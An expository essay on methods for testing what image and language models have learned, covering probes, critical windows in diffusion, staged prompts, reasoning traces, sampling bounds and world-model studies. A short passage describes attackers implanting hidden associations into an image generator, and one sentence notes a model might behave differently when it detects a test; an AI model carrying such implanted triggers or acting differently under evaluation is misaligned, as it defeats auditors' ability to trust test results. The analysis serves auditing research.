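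The researchers also trained models that received the hidden quantity as an input. Drift fell below 0.03 on all the mathematical tasks and to between 0.136 and 0.161 in the maze, but rose slightly for the pendulum. Because these models were newly trained, even their successes don't show that the original models represented the quantity. It therefore remains unclear whether the original models had learned the right mix but failed to produce it. As with guided images, the frequencies in the samples are a poor guide to those in the training data.

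### Concepts that the prompt never mentions

A generated picture sometimes contains a concept that the prompt did not ask for. *Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, 2026) describes earlier work in which attackers implanted associations that cause this. A prompt about a president writing a speech consistently produced a president in a red tie, which an auditor could not have detected by reading the prompts alone. Unrelated prompts produced normal pictures.

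Zheng and Fang's program searches for the missing description by adding candidate words to the prompt and using CLIP to score how well the longer prompt matches the pictures. It then blends and alters the word vectors of the best candidates, converts the results back to real tokens, and repeats the process. The auditor doesn't need access to the image generator's internals or a guess at the concept.

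The test had six cases, including the president and Albert Einstein in a top hat. To get pictures with known hidden concepts, the researchers had a language model write the concepts into the prompts, gave those prompts to Midjourney, and then showed their program only the original prompts. The results therefore measure how well the program recovers a concept, not how often generators add concepts that the prompt didn't request.

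If a product's prompt rewriter adds a red tie to a prompt for a president, Zheng and Fang's method might recover the tie from the pictures, but the tie would have come from the rewriter and not from the image model. Every picture also contains details that its prompt leaves out. To conclude that a model associates presidents with red ties, an auditor would also need to count how often the ties appear and compare that with how often they appear for other prompts.

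### Having information and using it

Language models allow closer tests of hidden knowledge because researchers can compare a model's answers with its internal state. They often do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a probe only on cause-and-effect questions whose facts agreed with common sense. They then tested it on 80 questions whose facts contradicted common sense, such as those set in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer.

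Across eight models, the probe recovered the answer that fitted the story at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right causal direction but often fail to express it.

This is hard to assess, because a model's internal state depends on the whole prompt and may contain most of the information needed to work out the answer. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 23 and the internal state records both numbers. A probe that could multiply would output 391 even if the model had never computed it. Researchers favour linear probes because they can't do much computing of their own, but a linear probe can still learn a shortcut.

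The probe may have done well partly by detecting how each question was phrased, because the questions came in pairs that asked whether one thing caused another and then the reverse. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the format and the right answer were partly confounded, and base their claim on a more carefully controlled set of stories. On that set, the probe was right every time on Qwen2.5-14B, but so was the model. The controls therefore support the probe but do not reproduce the gap between what the model has learned and what it answers. When the researchers left two related groups of stories out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered all of them correctly.

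They also tested whether the model used the information. Removing the direction encoding this information from Qwen2.5-7B's internal state reduced the difference between its responses to paired questions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. So the model uses this direction, at least to distinguish a question from its reverse. But pushing the state along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole state at a late layer with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. I wouldn't rely much on that figure, since the replacement state may already have contained the answer.

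Changing the question gave more direct evidence, because the model produced the answers itself and no probe could have supplied them. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and one the other way, its score rose from 26.3% to 98.8%. The arrow question may be easier, though. If smoking prevents cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, as common sense would suggest.

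I think a model has learned something if it gives the right answer to another prompt that doesn't reveal the answer, and still does when that prompt is reworded. An intervention can also be good evidence if it adds little to the original request and fails on a similar model that lacks the ability. The experiments with small blue circles come close to this standard. The request already included blue, the intervention only strengthened it, and earlier copies of the model didn't respond to the intervention. By contrast, pasting a finished picture of a small blue circle into the last denoising step would produce the right output from almost any model.

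A successful probe on its own supports only the claim that the network contains the information in a form a simple classifier can read, and only if the tester has ruled out shortcuts. A diffusion classifier supports a slightly stronger claim because it relies on the network's own noise predictions. It shows that the network uses the caption when predicting noise in a supplied picture, which is a different task from drawing that picture from scratch.

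Hidden knowledge also doesn't change what an ordinary prompt produces. In the runs where ordinary prompts kept failing, the model could still draw small blue circles when the request was slightly bluer. It would have been wrong to predict that an ordinary prompt would produce them, or to conclude that no input could.

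## When during generation the outcome is decided

Adding a word to a prompt can change a picture completely if the image generator has the word from the first denoising step, but may change almost nothing if the word arrives halfway through. The effect of a changed input therefore depends on when each feature of the output settles. A feature has settled once we could disturb the unfinished output, let the program finish, and almost always get the same feature. This is a stricter test than whether the output is already determined, because the seed and the prompt fix every pixel before the first step if the sampler adds no fresh noise after the start.

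### Two possible pictures

Suppose the training data contain only two pictures, equally common, and each picture is a single number, +1 or −1. Partway through generation, the program has a noisy value

x = a · picture + s · noise

Here a is the signal scale and s² is the variance of the noise, with a² + s² = 1. (In the earlier recipe for noisy images, √a did the job that a does here.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from +1 is

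P(+1|x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2ax/s²)]

When x = 0.5, the probability of +1 is about 0.53 early in generation (a = 0.1, s² = 0.99) and 0.99 late in generation (a = 0.9, s² = 0.19). By the later stage, there is too little noise for the other picture to have plausibly produced that value.

Now suppose the user switches to a prompt for which +1 is four times as common as −1. This multiplies the odds of +1 by four at any stage. If the run has reached x = −0.5, which points to the other picture, the probabilities of +1 are:

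| Stage | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early (a = 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Late (a = 0.9) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The output will probably follow the new prompt if the switch happens early in generation, but will almost certainly follow the original prompt if it happens late. Someone who tested only late changes would conclude that the prompt hardly matters.

Real pictures have many pixels, and the evidence from each one adds up. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, either all +1 or all −1. At a signal scale of 0.03, each pixel is almost pure noise, and the whole picture would look like noise to most people. But the sum of the pixels typically favours the right picture by more than 60 million to one. A preview can therefore look like static even when the outcome is already settled.

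### Critical windows

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, use methods from statistical physics to work out when during a run the group a picture will belong to is settled. If two groups differ by a similar amount in each of d pixels, this happens when the signal scale is around 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 pixels. Until then the run can end in either group, and the remaining steps determine which member of the group it produces.

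To measure when the outcome is decided, Biroli and colleagues stop a run partway, make two copies, and continue each with its own fresh noise. Copies made at the start end in the same group half the time, and copies made near the end practically always do. They also find a third stage, in which the run heads for one training picture. Their analysis of that stage assumes a network that has fitted its training data exactly. In practice, developers avoid this stage by using large datasets and networks that fit less exactly.

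*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same three stages for diffusion over discrete symbols instead of continuous values. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in models that generate two linked kinds of data together, the strength of the link affects when the groups separate. So we can't assume that the timing measured on one system holds for another.

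*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) studies the narrow stretches of generation in which particular features emerge. The test adds noise to a finished picture up to some level, then denoises it again. If the new picture keeps the feature, the feature was already decided when generation reached that noise level. Unlike the copying test, this test also works on deterministic samplers, where two copies would finish identically.

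In one of their examples, the data are numbers in four clusters, centred on −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. Noise hides a difference between clusters once the signal scale has shrunk it to about the size of the noise, here about one unit. The gap of 200 within each pair disappears at a scale of about 1/200, and the gap of nearly 30,000 between the pairs at about 1/30,000. When noise is added to a number from the −14,900 cluster and then removed, the number returns to that cluster if the noise was slight. With more noise it can return to either negative cluster, and with a great deal it can return to any of the four. Generation starts from noise and removes it, so it settles the sign first and the exact cluster later.

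Li and Chen tried the test on 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, using CLIP to label the features. Agreement with the original background fell by 25% as the noise increased from 480 to 490 steps out of 500, and agreement on the car's size fell by 15% between 470 and 490. Colour changed less abruptly, between 450 and 470. Generation starts at the noisiest step, so background and size settled within about the first 30 steps and colour by about the 50th. In a separate test on 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, agreement on gender dropped from over 80% to about 50% within four steps.

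The theory applies only when pictures fall into well-separated groups, and many features don't divide pictures that way. As Li and Chen point out, an orange car should need less noise to turn red or yellow than to turn purple. So there may be no single moment when the colour is decided.

### Changing the prompt partway through

The butterfly and the hive are an example of what Huberman and colleagues call a contextual contradiction. Concept A contextually contradicts concept B if the model associates A with a third concept, C, that conflicts with B. For the butterfly, C is flowers, which conflict with the inside of a hive. Similarly, children can cry at Disneyland, but the model associates Disneyland with happiness.

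One of their prompts asks for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday. The first few steps produce night and a moon, which go with wolves and bats, and later steps don't undo this. So the researchers began the run with a prompt for a dog and a bird, then switched to the real one. The daylight stayed, and the dog and bird became a wolf and a bat. Substituting a rat for the bat worked badly because rats don't fly. The early layout had nothing in the air, and the run ended with a sitting wolf that had bat wings.

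To automate this, Huberman and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o the user's prompt, twenty worked examples and a timetable for a run of 50 steps:

| Steps | What forms |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Layout and the main areas of colour |
| 3–6 | Shape, size, pose and position of objects |
| 7–10 | Identity and material |
| 11 onwards | Fine detail |

GPT-4o checks the prompt for a contradiction and leaves it unchanged if it finds none. Otherwise, it writes up to three prompts and chooses the steps at which to switch between them. For a lion doing a handstand, it chose a man doing a handstand for steps 1–4, a man in a lion costume for steps 5 and 6, and the lion from step 7.

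The researchers tested the method on Whoops!, a set of 500 scenes that defy common sense, separately on 100 of its hardest prompts, and on ContraBench, a new set of 40 contradictory prompts. GPT-4o also scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the prompt. The table gives average scores over three seeds, multiplied by 20.

| System | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
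| FLUX.1 [dev] | 78.85 | 44.30 | 57.16 |
| FLUX with staged prompts | 85.10 | 62.13 | 66.16 |
| The same, switches moved by up to one step | 84.18 | 62.06 | 65.50 |
| The same, switches moved by up to two steps | 81.46 | 58.46 | 62.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.63 | 55.73 | 57.50 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with staged prompts | 85.87 | 64.40 | 65.33 |

GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and scored the results, which is a weakness. But 61 people also compared pictures, and they preferred the staged ones to ordinary FLUX pictures 81% of the time for accuracy and 63% for quality. On simple prompts without contradictions, the method made almost no difference (93.06 against 93.46).

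The staged prompts leave much of the problem unsolved. A score of 62 is about 3 out of 5, which the marking instructions define as the right subjects with important attributes or actions missing or wrong. Huberman and colleagues attribute 63.3% of the failures they analysed to unsuitable substitutes, 33.3% to things that FLUX can't draw well, such as an empty swimming pool, and only 3.3% to switching at the wrong time.

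The timing of the prompt switch still matters a great deal. In the lion example, the lion prompt is used for 44 of the 50 steps, so the benefit must come from using a different prompt in the first six. When the prompt changed from a duck guarding three ducklings to rubber duckies at step 14, only fine details changed. The butterfly in the hive is one of the method's successes, so the flower probably displaces the hive within the first few steps. The experiment can't identify the exact step, because the different early prompt changes everything that follows.

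### Objects and their reflections

In *LINA*, Yu and Lu (2025) studied scenes in which one thing causes another, such as a coloured object on a mirror and its reflection. In 97.8% of the successful pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the correct structure was identifiable within the first two to four of 28 steps. This figure leaves out the failures, so we can't tell from it whether wrong reflections also appear that early, or whether correct ones sometimes appear and then go wrong.

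Yu and Lu's correction method, LINA, gives firmer evidence that the early steps matter. It strengthens the parts of the prompt that describe relations and devotes more of the steps to the early, noisy stage. To isolate the effect of timing, they restored the standard schedule and left the rest of LINA unchanged.

| Success rate (%) | Reflections | Floating, sinking and balance | Easily confused arrangements |
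|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 80.4 | 54.2 | 54.4 |
| LINA with the standard schedule | 92.3 | 88.1 | 74.3 |
| LINA with more early steps | 97.4 | 92.3 | 79.5 |

The extra early steps helped on all three sets of prompts, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the method.

In a real room, the reflection depends on the object. To test whether this also holds in the generator, Yu and Lu erased the reflection from a picture and had the model fill it in with the object still visible. It succeeded 81.1% of the time, hardly better than its 80.4% when drawing the whole scene from scratch. They also left a reflection of the wrong colour in place and had the model redraw the object. The new object matched the prompt 94.0% of the time and matched the reflection 0.4% of the time. When they removed the prompt and left only the object, the model restored the reflection in 2.2% of cases.

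Yu and Lu conclude that the model derives an object and its reflection separately from the prompt. If so, painting a ball blue in a half-finished picture may not turn its reflection blue. The user would also have to change the prompt early enough in the generation process.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model adds one token at a time, but it can represent a word internally before writing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this on rhyming couplets by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could link to particular words or ideas. In one poem, features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model began the line that ends in "rabbit". They were also active later, just before the model wrote "like", which leads up to the rhyme.

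To test whether early activity affects the result, the researchers intervened on it. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit", another possible ending. When they injected features for "rabbit" and for "green" in 25 random poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The rest of the line changed too, though not always sensibly. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude gained the line "Who loved to chat like a rabbit."

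In these poems, "like" comes before "rabbit" but depends partly on the plan to write "rabbit", so the order of the words is not a reliable guide to which depends on which. A change to the first line could alter the second line from its first word, because it could change which rhyme the model is preparing.

The features at the line break depend only on the text so far, so a second run on the same text would produce them again. The plan therefore isn't a secret choice, like a person thinking of a number. An early plan makes some endings much more likely, but an unlikely draw can still lead to a different ending.

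Rhyme also restricts the ending of a line far more than ordinary prose does, and the experiment covers only one model. The 70% figure measures how often an artificial intervention succeeded, not how often Claude plans its sentences.

### Written reasoning and the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning before its answer may already have settled on the answer. A comment under *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the same research, compares the rhymes with a maths example in which Claude settles on the number a calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead to it. In such a case, the written steps would be a poor guide to what the model would answer if the question changed. We can't tell from one example how often this happens.

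Explanations written after the answer can also be wrong about how the model got there. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. Inside the model, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anyone who believed this would expect the first digit to depend on a carried 1, but it came from the rough estimate.

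In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) use a test that needs only the model's outputs. They cut off the end of a finished response and have the model continue from what remains many times. If nearly every continuation reaches the original answer, the answer was already decided by the cutoff point. The equivalent test for images adds noise to a finished picture and denoises it again.

The first test used a task where the right result was easy to predict. Llama 3.1 8B filled five blanks, each with two options, such as whether a pirate or a ninja jumped across the ship. The chance of getting the original answers again rose sharply at exactly the points where the text began to identify each choice.

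For written reasoning, Li and colleagues took 400 questions from each of seven tests and continued each response 100 times from every cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they found the following:

| Model | Responses with a critical window | Accuracy lower in those responses by |
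|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2% | 41 points |
| Phi-3 7B | 30.2% | 36 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.6% | 46 points |

Just before such a jump, the original answer was less than 50% likely. So in these responses, the model had not fixed the answer before it began to reason, and one short stretch of text largely determined it. In one example from Phi-3, the jump came where the model first wrote down a formula, and its final answer was 16/5 instead of the correct 2. The lower accuracy of responses with sudden jumps doesn't show that the jumps cause mistakes, because hard questions could cause both.

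Responses without a jump are harder to interpret. In some, the chance of reaching the original answer may rise gradually. In others, it may be high even after researchers cut all the reasoning. The model may have fixed the answer in advance, or it may work out the same answer each time, since it writes new reasoning in each continuation. To tell which, researchers would have to alter the reasoning, or stop the model from writing any, and see whether the answer changed.

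The test can also show when an edit came too late to affect the answer. Suppose a user rewrites the last step of a model's solution, lets the model continue, and gets the same answer. If the critical window came three steps earlier, changing that earlier step could still have produced a different answer, so the user's result doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

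## What input-output tests establish and what they leave open

Tests that need only inputs and outputs, such as having the model finish a cut-off answer a hundred times or counting the flowers in many pictures of hives, can provide purely statistical grounds for firm claims about outputs nobody has seen yet.

### What a random sample guarantees

Suppose a developer draws prompts at random from the requests that a system receives, and can reliably mark each output as a success or a failure. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 draws, this comes to

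0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497

A system that fails at least 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in 3,000 draws. A developer who sees no failures in that many draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After n draws without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

This calculation does not depend on the mechanism, so it applies equally well to a diffusion model, a lookup table or a group of illustrators. A similar calculation applies to systems that do fail. Whatever the true failure rate is, 3,000 draws will give an estimate within 2.5 percentage points of it at least 95% of the time.

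The same reasoning applies to a single prompt. If 3,000 runs of the hive prompt with fresh seeds produce no flowers, we can be confident that fewer than about one run in a thousand would produce one. A bound for a stream of requests is weaker evidence about any particular prompt because it concerns an average. Suppose one request in 10,000 puts an animal somewhere unusual, and the system gets every one of these wrong. These failures add 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and a random sample of 3,000 requests would include none of them 74% of the time. So the developer's claim could be true even if everyone who typed the hive prompt got a flower.

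A bound for one stream of requests can also tell us something about another. Let a(x) and b(x) be the shares of prompt x in the old and new streams, and f(x) the probability that it fails. If no prompt is more than k times as common in the new stream, then

new failure rate = Σ b(x) · f(x) ≤ k · Σ a(x) · f(x)

With k = 20, a limit of 0.1% becomes 2%. For an artist who asks only for animals in unusual places, k is at least 10,000 and the limit is over 100%, so it rules nothing out. Much the same is true for someone who deliberately searches for failures. The guarantee also no longer holds if the provider changes the model, or if the model behaves differently when it can detect a test.

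### Reliability as a ground for trust

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a philosophical version of this position for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Their computational reliabilism applies this to simulations, so scientists can be justified in believing a result without following the computation. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program and its results, varying the assumptions, the program's record of successes and failures, and expert judgment.

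This fits how people treat many other things. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

But we still have to decide which process to assess. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against reliabilism in general in 1998. A picture of a butterfly in a hive can be classed as the output of FLUX, of FLUX given a prompt about an animal, or of FLUX given a contradictory prompt. Huberman and colleagues found that FLUX does much worse on contradictory prompts than on simple ones, so the narrower category seems a better guide for someone who knows that the prompt is contradictory. If we keep narrowing the category, though, we end up with a single prompt, and only runs of that prompt count as evidence. The developer who chooses a stream of requests to sample faces the same problem.

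Computational reliabilism also has less support for trained networks than for simulations. A climate modeller starts from equations, so other scientists can check whether the program solves them and ask where they stop holding. The developer of an image generator has no such equations for butterflies, so the evidence that the generator is reliable comes mostly from its track record and its responses to varied inputs, which are further input-output tests.

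### Finding which words made the difference

Testers can also change the input deliberately. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes a method that looks for the smallest parts of a prompt that account for some property of the output. The method needs only the prompt, the outputs and a program that scores the outputs.

The user picks a property, such as negative sentiment, and a threshold. The algorithm runs the prompt several times, scores the outputs for that property, and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. It then replaces one word at a time with underscores and runs each altered prompt the same number of times. If masking a word takes the combined score below the threshold, that word is an explanation. The algorithm then tries groups of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any group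 that contains an explanation it has already found.

In one example, GPT-2 wrote 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", and their average sentiment was negative. Without "horrible", the average rose above zero, although many stories were still negative. The explanation depends on what the user asked for, because removing "horrible" might not have been enough if the user had wanted hardly any very negative stories.

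This test compares the output distributions of two prompts that somebody has run, so it can be good evidence that a word matters in its prompt. It doesn't show what a given run would have produced from the other prompt, or what "horrible" would do in a different prompt. The underscores may also have effects of their own.

The number of runs matters a great deal. In a case study on political leaning, Goethals and colleagues had two small models write news stories from headlines, with ten runs per version. Masking a word counted as an explanation if fewer than five of the ten stories leaned right. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning stories 60% of the time and masking any one word makes no difference. Each masked version still has a 17% chance of falling below the threshold, so the chance of at least one false explanation is

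1 − 0.834¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

With 100 runs per version and a threshold of 50, it would be about 0.16. The algorithm found an average of 3.06 explanations per headline for one model and 4.77 for the other, and some of these may have been due to chance.

### Rules that pass the same tests

More runs can rule out flukes, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that agree on every test. For example, one generator might draw a flower whenever the prompt mentions a butterfly, and another whenever it mentions a garden. If every test prompt mentions both, both generators will draw a flower every time.

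| Prompt | Butterfly rule | Garden rule |
|---|---|---|
| A butterfly in a garden | flower | flower |
| A spoon in a drawer | no flower | no flower |
| A butterfly in a hive | flower | no flower |
| A spoon in a garden | no flower | flower |

If butterflies and gardens always occur together in the tests, the rules will give the same predictions whether there are 3,000 prompts or three million. A single hive prompt would distinguish them, but the tester would have to suspect that the garden matters to think of trying it.

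With two cues, there are four possible combinations. Testing two of them leaves four rules that fit the results, since each untested combination could give a flower or not. With ten cues, there are 1,024 combinations, and testing 1,000 of them still leaves 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million. Most of these rules are contrived, and we may be right to ignore them. If so, our reason is a belief about which rules training tends to produce, because the remaining rules all fit the test results equally well.

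D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made this problem central to the study of trained models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those models can behave quite differently in other settings, even if only the random seed for training differed. Held-out data can't reveal the difference if they contain the same coincidences as the training data. The remedy is to write stress tests that break up particular coincidences, for example by putting the butterfly somewhere other than a garden.

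### Taxi routes with detours

A model can score well on an easy test even if it has learned little about the task. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a board with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, into which players drop discs. A move is legal unless its column is full. A program that picks a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

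In the main experiment, researchers trained language-model-style networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes for new pairs of places were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

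The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's move with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
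| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Without detours, the networks look equally competent, probably because a taxi in the shortest-route data is never off a sensible route. A network that continues familiar patterns of turns would give nearly the same directions as one that tracks its position on a map, until a detour takes the taxi off such a route.

Another test compared two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination ahead. A network with an accurate map should allow the same continuations after both. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, and the result included streets with impossible orientations. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

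For the random-walk network, this conclusion now looks wrong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current position from that activity at least 90% of the time. The network made mistakes when it lost track of where it was, mostly on long rides that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of its training but 5.4% of the test used to draw the map. The networks trained on shortest routes did seem to have poor maps, since position could be identified this reliably for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections.

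The failures under detours are real whatever caused them, but their cause affects what we should expect on untested routes. If the random-walk network's map had contained false streets, we would expect mistakes near those streets even on short trips. If the network instead loses track of its location on long rides, short trips should mostly be free of these mistakes. The original tests showed that the network failed but did not distinguish between these explanations.

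### Orbits and forces

A more accurate prediction doesn't necessarily come from a better grasp of the cause. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂, and the distance between them, r:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the size of the gravitational force. They applied it to five samples of solar systems and, for each sample, used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions.

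The software found five different formulas, all wrong. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions led the software to Newton's law every time. So the network's skill at predicting positions did not carry over to a closely related question about the same planets. This is only indirect evidence about how it predicted positions, because the further training changed the network and taught it a new task.

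*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the earlier study's division of each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. Neighbouring tokens were initially no more alike to the network than distant ones. With ordinary continuous coordinates and some noise added during training, the method a network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. When it was given only two, a linear probe could recover the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² = 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When it was given 100, the probe recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse very accurately (0.998).

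The ellipse-based networks also made smaller errors when predicting far ahead, so someone choosing a network by its test score would pick the one that worked more like Kepler. But if a passing star knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that computes the force from the last two positions should adjust almost immediately. One that fits an ellipse to 100 positions should go wrong, because most of those positions would be from before the disturbance. Liu and colleagues speculate more generally that force-based networks would cope better with unfamiliar cases, but tests on undisturbed orbits can't show whether that is true.

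### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even a test of every possible input leaves some questions open. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied tiny networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. Each network can produce only one picture, which is a complete record of its behaviour on the inputs under study.

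One network drew a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers used the standard method of gradually reducing errors to train a second network of the same shape to reproduce the skull. The two pictures were effectively identical.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing certain weights opened the skull's mouth wider or made it wink, and the image was still recognisably a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight nearly always broke the symmetry and produced meaningless distortions. The evidence is mostly pictures, and the researchers chose which to print, though they also published the full set.

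The difference doesn't matter to someone who will only run the finished networks on these pixels, because the complete test has already shown what each network produces from every input. It matters to a developer who plans to edit or retrain them, because identical outputs now don't mean that the same change will have the same effect on both. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar hidden disorder, but a tiny network that draws a skull is weak evidence about a model as large as FLUX.

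### When success requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that sufficiently broad success does reveal what a model has learned about causes, although the studies above might suggest that good performance never does.

They consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. The agent's regret is the best achievable average payoff minus its own average payoff. Interventions can change the environment by setting a variable to a fixed value or transforming its existing value, and random mixtures of these interventions are also allowed. The agent receives a description of each change but no chance to practise.

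An umbrella can illustrate how the proof works. Carrying it earns one point if it rains and loses one if it doesn't, and leaving it at home earns nothing. It normally rains on 20% of days. A tester announces that a machine will force rain with probability m and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is then

m + (1 − m) · 0.2

which passes one half at m = 0.375. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella at exactly that point, the tester can work backwards and recover the 20%.

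The tester can find out about causes in the same way. Suppose seeding the clouds raises the natural chance of rain to 40%. A perfect agent that is told about the seeding will switch at m = 0.167. But if somebody has pushed the barometer's needle to "rain", the agent should still switch at 0.375, since the needle doesn't affect the weather. An agent that has learned only that barometers and rain go together will switch too early and lose points.

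Richens and Everitt show that this works in general. If an agent has zero regret under every such change, then in almost every environment its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If its regret is small but not zero, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions.

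The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The proof also requires that the decision doesn't influence the variables that determine the payoff. That excludes driving a taxi, where every turn changes the taxi's position, although the researchers expect they could extend the result to such tasks.

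The theorem doesn't establish that any current generator meets these conditions, and failures such as the flower in the hive are evidence that FLUX doesn't. It also doesn't imply that researchers would find a tidy causal diagram in a network's weights, since it concerns only the information contained in the agent's decisions. Nor can it replace testing, because to infer from it that a generator has a causal model, we would first need to know that the generator succeeds under a vast range of interventions, which is largely what we wanted to find out.

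If the training data fit several different causal accounts, no method of training on those data alone can guarantee low regret under all the interventions considered. For example, if a model is trained only on texts in which experts write more formally, training can't guarantee that it will correctly predict the effect of a style guide, unless the texts include further evidence such as reports of experiments.

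The taxi networks are loosely consistent with the theorem, because the network that handled detours best also had the most accurate map. But there were only three networks, and the proof doesn't cover them.

### How well people predict a model's successes

Most users guess what else a model can do after seeing it get a few things right, rather than drawing random samples or running stress tests. Kumar and colleagues show how such a guess can fail. When they asked GPT-3 for the total of three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. For three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three. Most people who saw the first answer would expect the second to be right, because a person who can add one set of objects can add the other. We can't tell from six trials of an old model how common such cases are.

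In a broader study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues found that questions people considered easy also tended to be easier for the models. But no range of questions was so easy that users could count on the larger, further-trained models not to make mistakes. Human judgement was therefore of some use for predicting average success, but it couldn't identify questions the models would reliably answer correctly.

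For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people guessing, from what a model had got right or wrong, how it would do on another question. The questions came from 79 tasks. People's guesses followed consistent patterns, but the models often didn't perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

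Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses twenty, and not using the model scores zero. Users see a weak model make obvious mistakes, so they trust it with only 40 questions out of 100. It gets 39 right, for a total of 19 points. A stronger model impresses them so much that they trust it with all 100. It gets 95 right but scores −5 points, because users can't tell in advance which five questions it will get wrong.

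## How experiments on a model's internals test causal explanations

Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or add the last two and then the first. We can't tell which by giving it more sums, because both methods always produce the same total. But if we change the network's internal activity partway through the calculation, the two methods can give different totals.

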